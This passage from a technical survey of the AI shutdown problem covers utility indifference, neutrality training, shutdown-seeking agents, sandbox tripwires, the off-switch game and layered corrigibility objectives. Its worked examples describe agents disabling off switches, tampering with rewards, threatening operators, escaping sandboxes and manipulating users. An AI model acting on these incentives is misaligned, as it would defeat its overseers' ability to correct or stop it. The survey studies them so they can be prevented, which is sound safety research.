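The agent calculates $\theta$ from its current estimates, so the added reward changes as it learns. For the robot, being off is now always worth as much as being at work. The value of carrying on satisfies $V = 1 + 0.9V$, so $V = 10$, compared with 9 for disabling the switch. If the reward for work is 2 per step, the values are 20 and 18, so the robot still leaves the switch alone.

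These are also the values for an "ignorant" robot, which plans as if its operators would never use the switch. As Everitt and colleagues report in their literature review, Armstrong showed that indifference is in a certain sense equivalent to ignorance.

An indifferent agent therefore has no motive to keep its off switch working. If the wire comes loose and repairing it takes one step, the repair reduces the robot's value from 10 to 9, so the robot leaves the wire loose. The robot may even remove a working switch if it gains by doing so. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a simple version of indifference in which the agent lets people shut it down if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its value. But the agent might equally find a use for the button's parts, which would give it a slight reason to avoid shutdown. If the robot could use the wire to earn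 an extra 0.1 once, without losing a step of work, removing the wire would raise its value from 10 to 10.1.

The agent also fails to prepare for shutdown, so Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, warn that it may build subagents that don't obey a shutdown instruction. They list assumptions under which indifference does keep people in control. The main one is that the agent's actions when it plans for no shutdown also leave people watchful and able to shut down both the agent and its subagents. The agent must also treat every instruction as possible and lose nothing by being cautious. Indifference doesn't make these assumptions true, so the designers have to ensure them by other means.

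Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, uses a simulated car factory to show why the compensating reward must be exact. The agent receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, the reward for a petrol car is −2. The agent can give up a tenth of a step's production to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman tried seven rewards for electric cars built after the press. The agent lobbied for a later press when this reward was below 2, for an earlier press when it was above 2, and not at all when it was exactly 2. A wider range of rewards works for the robot because it would lose a whole step's reward by disabling its switch.

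Building on Armstrong's idea, Holtman adds a safety layer that calculates the right adjustment to the agent's reward when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues had proved that their own designs didn't ensure subagents would obey shutdown commands. Holtman proves that the new layer ensures this in a large set of "non-hostile" universes, and that the agent has an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. In a hostile universe, other forces may be strong enough to break the layer. In Holtman's simulations, the agent predicts its world perfectly from the start, so they don't show how the layer would work in an agent that has to learn.

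### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley asks which assumptions about an agent lead to interference with its shutdown button. The first of the three theorems concerns an agent with three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to cause someone to press it. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. The theorem has six conditions, which use the word "lottery" for a set of possible futures with their probabilities:

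| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else it could choose |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose at the next step and takes this into account now |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It cares about what happens, not about whether it tried to manipulate the button |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two lotteries it is indifferent between makes no difference to it |
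| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C |
| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B |

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause it. Let $P$ be the lottery that follows a press and $U$ the one that follows if nobody presses. If the probability of a press is $g$ when the agent leaves the button alone and $f < g$ when it tries to prevent a press, its choice is between

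$$g P + (1-g)\,U \qquad \text{and} \qquad f P + (1-f)\,U$$

An agent that prefers $U$ also prefers the option that makes $U$ more likely, and an agent that prefers $P$ likewise tries to raise the probability of a press. Even the slightest preference leads to interference, because the agent gives up nothing by interfering in this setting. If the robot could disable its switch or switch itself off without losing that step's reward, 1 would be the only off-state reward at which it neither avoided nor sought shutdown.

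This result does not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent will usually have one. The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If it is indifferent, even a small improvement to one lottery would make the agent prefer that one.

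Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 facts to a short run with 3. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, it can lack a preference in at most six. In all the others, it has a reason to influence when it is shut down.

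The third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to be useful will sometimes accept a loss now to prevent or cause shutdown later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first. Suppose also that it is indifferent between shutting down right after discovering 50 facts and staying on for one more step without discovering any. By transitivity, it prefers discovering nothing in the first step and 101 facts in the second to discovering 50 facts and then shutting down. It would therefore give up 50 facts in the first step to prevent the shutdown, and a more patient agent would give up more.

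To be sure that an agent won't interfere, designers have to make it violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley considers several candidates:

- Designers could train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. But it might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The dislike might also be too weak when the agent has a lot to gain.
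- They could make the agent impatient. The robot leaves its switch alone at a 5% risk of shutdown if its discount factor is below about 0.82. But it then gives a reward ten steps away less than 14% of its full weight, so it is less useful for long tasks.
- They could give up Option Set Independence, as utility indifference does. The correction $\theta$ makes the value of being off depend on what the agent could have earned by staying on.
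- They could give up Completeness, which is Thornley's own proposal.

### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Thornley proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is a run up to shutdown. A robot with such preferences would rather deliver ten parcels in ten steps than nine in ten steps, but would have no preference between ten parcels in ten steps and twenty in twenty steps. It would still have no preference if either run included one more parcel, so the robot has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent. Completeness rules out such gaps.

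Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for choosing under uncertainty called Neutrality+. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state the rule as follows. If two options could both lead to the same finite set $L$ of run lengths, the agent gives each option $X$ a score

$$S(X) = \sum_{l \in L} u_l(X)$$

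where $u_l(X)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the run has length $l$, and it chooses the option with the higher score. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die.

To apply the rule to the robot, suppose it runs for at most ten steps, counts parcels without discounting, and can make shutdown very unlikely but not impossible. In a run of length $l$, the robot earns $l$ by carrying on and $l-1$ by disabling the switch in the first step. The sums over all ten lengths are 55 and 45, so it carries on. If the reward for work doubles, the sums are 110 and 90, and it still carries on. The designers don't have to set a value for the off state.

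Unlike an indifferent agent, this robot prepares for shutdown. Suppose it could work on a project that pays 11 at the end of the tenth step and nothing before. An indifferent robot plans as if it will complete all ten steps, so it chooses the project over delivering ten parcels. The neutral robot keeps delivering parcels because they add 55 to its sum, while the project adds only 11, all from a single length.

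But the rule only discourages interference that reduces the robot's reward. If disabling the switch didn't reduce it, both sums would be 55 and the rule wouldn't favor either option. If the robot also earned an extra 0.1 from the wire at every length, it would disable the switch. The problem of the useful button parts therefore also affects this design.

### Training agents to be neutral

Developers can't simply write such preferences into a neural network, so they need a reward function that produces them. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents in a single gridworld with a method called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent collects coins before a fixed shutdown time, which it can delay by moving onto a button. It plays the same grid many times in a row, and the reward for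 collecting a coin of value $c$ in round $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,a - \frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $a$ is how many times the agent has already chosen a run of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by $m$ removes the advantage of longer runs, since collecting every coin within reach earns the same total at any length.

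The power of $\lambda$ discourages repetition. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the agent chooses between a short and a long run in each round. If it chose the long run in the first two rounds, its reward in the third is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.11 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and to collect as many coins as it can in either case.

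Cullen and colleagues tested whether larger models learn this behaviour and apply it in new grids. They measured "usefulness", the share of coins an agent collected out of those available for its chosen run length, and "neutrality", how randomly it chose that length. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Deep reinforcement learning agents trained on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, scored about 0.75 on both usefulness and neutrality when tested on 200 grids with new designs. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one of two lengths about 79% of the time, which is still some way from an even choice. The agents were 11% (PPO) and 18% (A2C) more useful than agents rewarded only for coins, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit the training grids. A language model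 that picked from five written courses of action scored 1.0 on usefulness and 0.96 on neutrality.

In these grids, a perfectly neutral agent delays its shutdown half the time, which nobody would want from a deployed robot. For safety, it matters whether agents trained this way also refuse to give anything up to change when they are shut down, as Neutrality+ requires. A later version of the study, summarised in the post *Towards shutdownable agents*, tested this with language models in situations unlike their training. Training roughly halved Qwen's average probability of giving something up to influence shutdown, from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost zero. This is evidence that the training generalises, but an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never give anything up to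 influence shutdown.

### Objections to neutral agents

The 2026 critique *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that neutral agents give up too much performance. It describes a grid in which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that counting total coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. But an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer runs, and that preference could lead it to resist shutdown.

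How serious this drawback is in practice depends on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, the robot has no reason to give up a delivery to recharge. The pit poses the same problem. Suppose again that the robot can run for ten steps and that the shortcut earns 1.5 once but leads to the pit with probability 0.2. The sum for carrying on is 55. If falling into the pit ends the run, the sum for the shortcut is 60, because the robot ignores the change in the run's length. If the run continues in the pit with a reward of 0 until the operators switch the robot off, the sum for the shortcut is 51, and the robot avoids it. The designers therefore have to count only an authorised shutdown as the end of a run.

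Another objection is that a capable agent might only pretend to be neutral during training. Developers might prevent this by starting the training before the agent has any preference for longer runs, since an agent that never acquires one has no reason to pretend. However, this assumes that the agent learns not to care about shutdown in general, rather than learning how to behave in grids or answer questions about them. The fall from 0.62 to 0.30 suggests that it learns some of both.

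Neutral agents might also build subagents that aren't neutral. They wouldn't use extra resources to hide this, so people would have a better chance of noticing. As with corrigible agents, though, they might still build such subagents if these took fewer resources to build than neutral ones.

### Agents whose goal is to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal. Like the agents with negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied, such an agent would be useless if it could reach its off switch immediately. Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose that people block its access to the switch until it has completed its tasks, for example by locking the switch in a safe.

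The obstacles also act as a tripwire. If developers worry that the agent might learn to hack, they can lock the safe with a code that only a capable hacker could break. An agent that learns to break the code opens the safe and shuts itself down, so the developers discover the danger when the agent is already off.

Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages. Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and developers can train for it by rewarding an agent whenever it presses a shutdown button. They think the exact balance that utility indifference requires would be much harder to train. A shutdown goal also limits how far an agent will go to make sure it has succeeded. An agent that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain it has made enough, so it may keep using resources to check, whereas an agent that has shut down can't do anything more.

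Training could still distort the goal. An agent that learned to value pressing the button, rather than shutting down, might disable the button so that it could keep pressing it. An agent that expected only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop people from disabling it permanently while it was off. An agent that regarded all its copies as itself might cause great damage to shut them all down.

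Soares and colleagues object that a shutdown-seeking agent has an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off. In the robot example, suppose the off state earns 1.3 per step and the robot can't reach the switch. Carrying on is worth about 10.93. A step spent threatening its operators earns nothing, but a successful threat leads to an off state worth 13. Threats are worthwhile if each has more than about a 59% chance of success, so operators who always switch off a threatening robot would teach it to make threats.

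Goldstein and Robinson reply that this shows designing the obstacles well is hard, not impossible. Suppose an agent that should produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones instead, so that people will turn it off. The developers can turn it off and change the next version so that misbehaviour is a worse route to shutdown than doing the task. They might also respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the agent with too little computing power to manipulate anyone but delays the full shutdown it seeks. Or they could use shutdown-seeking agents only to test their methods and deploy agents with other goals. This avoids the manipulation in deployment but also gives up the tripwire there.

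These replies hold only if the manipulation does no lasting harm before the agent is shut down. That is plausible if the agent shows people disturbing pictures, but less so if it could carry out a serious threat. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist modification, because removing its goal would make shutdown less likely. It therefore accepts shutdown but is not fully corrigible.

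### A safety valve with two boxes

Conitzer develops the idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* by adding a secondary goal. The agent should shut down if it can, and otherwise do useful work. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as the developers can make it, and a simple button between them shuts the agent down.

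Every dangerous ability should provide a quick way out of the inner sandbox. For example, the developers might set up a public website that shuts the agent down as soon as it receives a visit. If the agent gained unrestricted access to the web, it could reach its main goal by visiting the site, without first using that access for anything else.

Conitzer treats manipulation the same way. If the agent can manipulate people through its text interface but can't leave the inner sandbox, the sandbox is too strong. Developers could add puzzles about what other people think and want, and solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. An agent that could solve them would then do so and shut down before it had a reason to threaten or deceive anyone. Conitzer acknowledges that developers may misjudge which task is easier.

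To make the requirements explicit, Conitzer lists assumptions under which developers would never create a dangerous agent. For every dangerous combination of abilities, there must be a weaker combination such that

1. it is enough to escape from the inner sandbox,
2. the developers test an agent with abilities between the two levels before they build anything stronger,
3. that agent immediately escapes and presses the button, and
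4. the developers then stop building stronger agents.

The short proof is that before any dangerous agent could exist, a weaker one would have shut itself down, and the developers would have stopped. Conitzer presents the result as informal and calls the assumptions strong. Abilities might increase suddenly, which would violate the second assumption. The third could fail if the agent delayed its escape, for example because earlier training had taught it to complete every objective it receives.

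The fourth depends entirely on what people do. After an agent has shut itself down, its developers have a useful system that no longer works, and the easiest fix is to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent. If they do this each time, they may eventually have an agent that can't reach the button but can do serious harm through its interface. They may also have come to depend on its work by the time it finds a way to shut itself down.

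## Can doubt about the goal, or a higher rule, make an agent accept shutdown?

Most of the agents described so far know what they are supposed to maximise, so a shutdown reduces their reward without giving them any reason to think their plans were bad. But if an agent is trying to serve its operators and isn't sure what they want, their decision to switch it off is evidence about its plan. Designers can also keep the agent's goal unchanged and add a higher-ranked rule that protects the off switch.

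### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a game between a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the robot's plan would be worth to her. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan at once, for example by disabling its off switch.
- It can propose the plan and wait, and the human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.
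- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose, for illustration, that the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Carrying out the plan at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a human who makes no mistakes allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch working.

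Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

The human's decision must depend on what the plan is worth. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and waiting would never be better than both alternatives. In the robot example, the 5% risk of shutdown is unrelated to the plan's worth, like the risk of being struck by lightning, so the robot protects itself.

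Now suppose the operators switch the robot off as soon as its work turns harmful, which has a 5% chance of happening in each step. Only the operators can tell when this happens, and every further step of work would lose them 1 instead of earning them 1. Carrying on is still worth 6.90, because the robot works and shuts down as often as before. But disabling the switch is now worth only about 4.1 instead of 9, even if the robot later switches itself off at the best moment. So the robot leaves the switch alone, although its risk of shutdown is the same.

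### How reliable must the human be?

People make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e) \cdot 10 - 0.4\,e \cdot 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This falls to 2 when $e$ is 0.4, and beyond that the robot does better by bypassing her. If a plan is more likely to be good than bad, and would gain or lose the same amount, waiting is better only while the human's error rate is below the probability that the plan is bad. A robot that is 95% sure its plan is good therefore does better by waiting only if she errs less than 5% of the time, and a robot that is certain does worse by waiting if she makes any errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

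A single answer can end the robot's deference. Suppose the human's error rate is 0.1 and she approves the plan. The robot's probability that the plan is good rises from 0.6 to about 0.93. The remaining 7% chance that the plan is bad is less than the human's error rate, so the robot acts without asking the next time the same plan comes up. Even if she then ordered it to stop, its probability would only fall back to 0.6 (assuming her mistakes are independent), and going ahead would still be worth more than stopping.

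In practice, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a function $\pi(U)$, the probability that the human allows a plan worth $U$, which rises smoothly with $U$. If the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, its incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

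where $C$ is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's answer depends strongly on the plan's value. The second is what her interventions would cost if they were random. The robot waits when $\Delta$ is positive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

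Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about the goal matches the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as doubtful as possible. They also find that exaggerating the uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. They note that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about the goal in their game. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

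In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. Giving the human more information, or the machine less, can make the machine less willing to wait for the human's decision, because waiting itself conveys information.

### Caution about the goal

An agent that plans for the worst case among its models of the world may resist shutdown, because a reward of 0 forever is the worst future it considers. Planning for the worst case about the goal can have the opposite effect. In the case above, the plan is worth −10 at worst. Acting then gives −10, waiting gives −10$e$, and being off gives 0. If the human ever makes mistakes, the robot's most cautious choice is to switch itself off.

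The table shows how this depends on what else could happen. In every row, the human knows the true values and has an error rate of 0.1.

| What the plan may be worth | Value of being off | Worst case of acting | Worst case of waiting | Cautious choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or −10 | 0 | −10 | −1 | Switch itself off |
| 10 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Act without asking |
| 10 or −10 | −20 | −10 | −11 | Act without asking |

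Caution makes an agent more likely to accept shutdown when being off avoids something worse, and more likely to resist it when being off is the worst outcome the agent considers. In the last row, the human prefers even the bad plan to switching the robot off, so she would only use the switch by mistake.

Milder pessimism can make the robot more willing to wait for the human instead of switching itself off. If the robot raises its probability that the plan is bad from 0.4 to 0.5, it waits as long as the human's error rate is no higher than 0.5. If it raises the probability to 0.9, the plan looks so poor that the robot waits only if the error rate is below 0.1, and otherwise switches itself off.

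### When the right goal isn't among the hypotheses

The off-switch game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine learns the goal by observing and asking. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey shows that the machine may not obey a shutdown command if the programmers make a mistake in the list of possible goals.

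In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One time in ten, the programmers get a sign wrong and the robot maximises $2 + 52\theta$ instead. The faulty robot assigns the risky action a value of 2 or 54, both more than 1, so nothing the human tells it about $\theta$ can change its choice. If the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50. This happens 5% of the time, so it lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases combined can add.

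Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help. The faulty robot has no hypothesis under which shutting down would be right, so it treats the order as one of the human's occasional random mistakes. The off-switch game theorem doesn't apply, because the true hypothesis isn't among those the robot considers.

If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one anyway. This earns 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. But the robot knows about the hard-coding. If it can reach the risky outcome by another route that avoids the point where a shutdown order takes effect, a faulty robot takes that route and the large loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down is no better, because a robot that works correctly then shuts down too.

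Carey also criticises a test that Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting a wrong model. The robot obeys for a set number of steps, then acts on its own only if its model has predicted the human's orders accurately. Suppose the robot's program confuses a good action with a bad one, and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either. The robot registers every human order as the same action, so it scores perfectly on the test. It then performs the bad action indefinitely, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

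Carey instead proposes a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks a design within CIRL could meet these requirements.

### More rounds, harder questions and costly answers

Even a robot with the right list of goals may not accept shutdown if the game changes slightly. The online post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* relaxes three assumptions in turn and looks for a fix each time.

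If the game lasts 100 rounds, the robot has something to lose by shutting down. Suppose it proposes one of two actions and the human tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but the other might be good and there are 99 rounds left, so instead of shutting down it skips a turn and proposes the other action in the next round. The post fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the action without shutting the robot down. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the robot can infer that nothing else it could do is better than being off.

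Longer plans are also harder to judge, so the human makes more mistakes and the robot has more reason to overrule her. The robot could instead ask her only about small, simple steps. A commenter doubts that small steps are always easier to judge, since a person approving every bit a machine sent over the internet would have no idea what the bits would do.

Asking about every small step takes up a lot of the human's time. With an error rate of 0.1, waiting in the example above is worth 5 and acting is worth 2, so the robot asks only if asking reduces the value of waiting by less than 3. A household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be too annoying to be of much use. A robot that acts without asking when it is fairly sure, but still shuts down when told to, may be more useful, though it isn't clear whether it counts as corrigible. In most of the post's examples, a robot that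 disobeyed a shutdown order paused or asked again instead of going ahead with the rejected plan, so the post calls for research on approximate corrigibility.

In the comments, a contributor to the post defends CIRL against Carey's criticism by noting that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. The contributor believes CIRL's inventors never claimed it would work despite the errors Carey introduced. The contributor also doubts that strict corrigibility is attainable or desirable, and would prefer an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, provided its uncertainty is well calibrated.

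Another commenter argues that human error does little harm if the robot has an accurate model of it. The danger comes from a wrong model of how people's actions reflect their values, and it grows as the robot learns more. Once a machine has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them, which Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference. If it has wrongly concluded that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss a request for chocolate as a bias. Designers can include a wider range of models or use learning methods that are less sensitive to a wrong one, but no list of models is complete. The commenter adds that CIRL lets people correct what the machine believes about its goal, but not how it forms those beliefs.

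*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) examines an agent that treats its goal as settled and ignores the chance that people might correct it. Such an agent expects to achieve more if people are less likely to override it, even if its goal is human welfare. That goal gives it a reason to keep people alive and well, but not to leave the people who hold the off switch in charge. Suppose 100 people oversee an agent that serves a million. If taking control from those 100 destroyed all their welfare and affected nobody else, total welfare would fall by 0.01%, so the agent would do it for any larger expected gain. Clark's argument assumes that welfare adds up across people and that only the overseers are harmed. It fails if the agent thinks an override might correct an error in its goal or in how it pursues that goal. An agent that is certain about its goal but doubts its own competence can therefore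 still have a reason to keep its overseers.

### A rule ranked above the task

Doubt protects the switch only while the human's answer is worth more than the robot's own judgement. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, instead proposes objectives that rank above the task and reward deference directly. The paper begins with a no-go proposition about agents that maximise a single stream of rewards. It concerns environments with a finite number of states, only partly visible to the agent, that contain three things:

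- an action that switches the agent off for good, with a reward of 0 in every later step
- an action that tampers with the reward, replacing all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary one
- catastrophic states to which the designers' reward function mistakenly gives a positive reward.

Nayebi proves that no single reward function makes an agent meet all five of Soares and colleagues' formal criteria for corrigibility in every such environment. Like the robot, the agent avoids the off state whenever another course of action has positive value. It tampers with its reward as soon as it can, because nothing else yields as much reward. In some of these environments, the only way to get an unusually large reward involves a catastrophe, and the agent takes it.

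The proposition is narrower than its name suggests because it fixes the value of shutdown at 0, which several of the designs in the last section are meant to change. The tampering argument also assumes an agent that tries to maximize the reward signal itself, unlike the "realistic" agents of Everitt and colleagues.

Nayebi's own agent multiplies each of five scores by a weight and adds up the results. The weights in the table are one possible choice for a task worth between −10 and 10.

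| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 100 |
| Access to the switch | Minus the change in the expected chance that the switch works | 70 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | 50 |
| Reversibility | Minus the average change in how well the agent could achieve various other goals, from −1 to 0 | 40 |
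| Task | The task's own reward, from −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the agent acts without approval, its deference score changes from 1 to −1, which lowers its total score by 200. The most it could gain from truthfulness, reversibility and the task together is 100 + 40 + 20 = 160, so no task reward within the limits can make up for the loss. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, if the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and has as little impact as possible, and only then pursues the task.

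Unlike the doubtful robot, this agent waits no matter how unreliable the human is. In the earlier example, if the human answers at random, waiting is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, but the agent still waits. Its operators lose some value whenever their judgement is worse than the agent's, and they have to answer every time.

In a real system, the agent would have to learn these scores. Nayebi proves that the probability of unsafe behaviour in a single round is then at most $C(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the loss from imperfect planning, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned total, and $C$ depends on the gaps. With the weights in the table and reversibility scored as either −1 or 0, $C$ is 0.1. An error of 0.01 in the deference score can change the total by 1, which raises the bound to 40%. The error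 must also be small in every possible situation, including those that never came up in training.

### Why a large penalty isn't a strict rule

Over many rounds, adding up weighted scores can lead the robot to disable its switch after all. Suppose it asks for approval in every step and its operators switch it off with probability 0.05, after which all its scores are 0. While it works, it earns 100 for deference, 50 for truthfulness and 1 for the task. This is worth 151/0.145 ≈ 1,041 in total. If it disables the switch, that step costs it 160, counting the full penalty for irreversibility. Afterwards it can keep proposing actions and earn 151 per step for ever, although the human can no longer stop it. Disabling the switch is therefore worth

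$$-160 + 0.9 \cdot 1{,}510 \approx 1{,}199$$

The robot would disable the switch even if the task earned it no points, because it would then keep earning points for deference. By the same calculation, it would do so under any other positive weights in the required order.

Nayebi's theorem for many rounds rules this out by assuming that the gaps between the weights are larger than anything the agent could gain or lose later. In the proof, Nayebi acknowledges that raising the weights can't satisfy this assumption if the discount factor is 1/2 or more, and suggests limiting the size of the rewards instead. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so the theorem as it stands doesn't cover it.

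A strict rule avoids the problem because the robot never trades the rule off against anything. The robot first rules out every action that would stop the switch from working, and only then compares rewards. That leaves carrying on, worth 6.90, and switching itself off, worth 0, so it carries on. It would do the same even if disabling the switch earned a reward of 1,000 per step. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines a rule of this kind with doubt about human preferences. In that model, the robot can defer to the human, block its own shutdown or cause it, and a shutdown instruction takes priority over any amount of task reward.

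Strict priority has its own problem when the robot is uncertain about the effects of its actions. If one delivery route has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the switch and another has a one-in-two-million chance, the robot must always take the second, even if doing so halves the number of deliveries. Designers can let the robot ignore risks below some threshold, but it may then take many small risks that add up, as it could with a reset policy that checked one action at a time.

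The agent must also retain its rules. In Nayebi's model, an agent passes the same five objectives to every agent it creates, but an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a method would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. It is feasible, however, to check whether the agent will violate corrigibility within a limited number of steps.

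### When stopping does harm

An agent that always obeys can still do harm. In Nayebi's example, a task is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the human approves everything. The agent asks, receives approval and does the task, which is worse than shutting down. Obedience also doesn't help if the shutdown itself is dangerous, as in the last row of the table on cautious choices, where being off is worth −20.

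In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt define a stricter property, "shutdown instructability", which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the agent and any subagents shut down.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her than stopping it. The agent must behave in a way that ensures this.
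- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least 0, where 0 is a neutral result.

An agent with all three properties provably benefits the human, or at least does her no harm on average. She requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which is not harmful because the agent is cautious.

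An agent that lacks caution could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose a robot is carrying a tank of acid over a walkway when its operator notices that it is heading for the wrong building, where the acid will do damage worth −10. If she cuts the power, the robot will drop the tank on the walkway, which is worse, at −20. She is vigilant, so she lets it continue and loses 10, even though the robot would have obeyed her. If it could put the tank down safely before switching off, stopping would be worth 0 and she would stop it. A cautious robot would close the walkway first, or choose a route on which it could stop safely at any point.

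Caution is a requirement on the average outcome, so a robot can satisfy it even if shutdown would be disastrous in rare situations. If shutdown would leave the operator with a utility of −50 in 1% of situations and 1 in the rest, the average is 0.49 and the robot meets the requirement. Operators who may need to stop the robot at any time would want the requirement to hold in every situation.

Carey and Everitt also show that obedience and vigilance both hold exactly when the human would still do at least as well as by shutting the agent down if her preferences changed, as long as she remained vigilant. An agent that correctly guesses what she wants can fail this test. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out from her reply whether she really wants the conversation to end, and then does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down exactly when it should, but it would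 fail a user who simply wanted it to obey.

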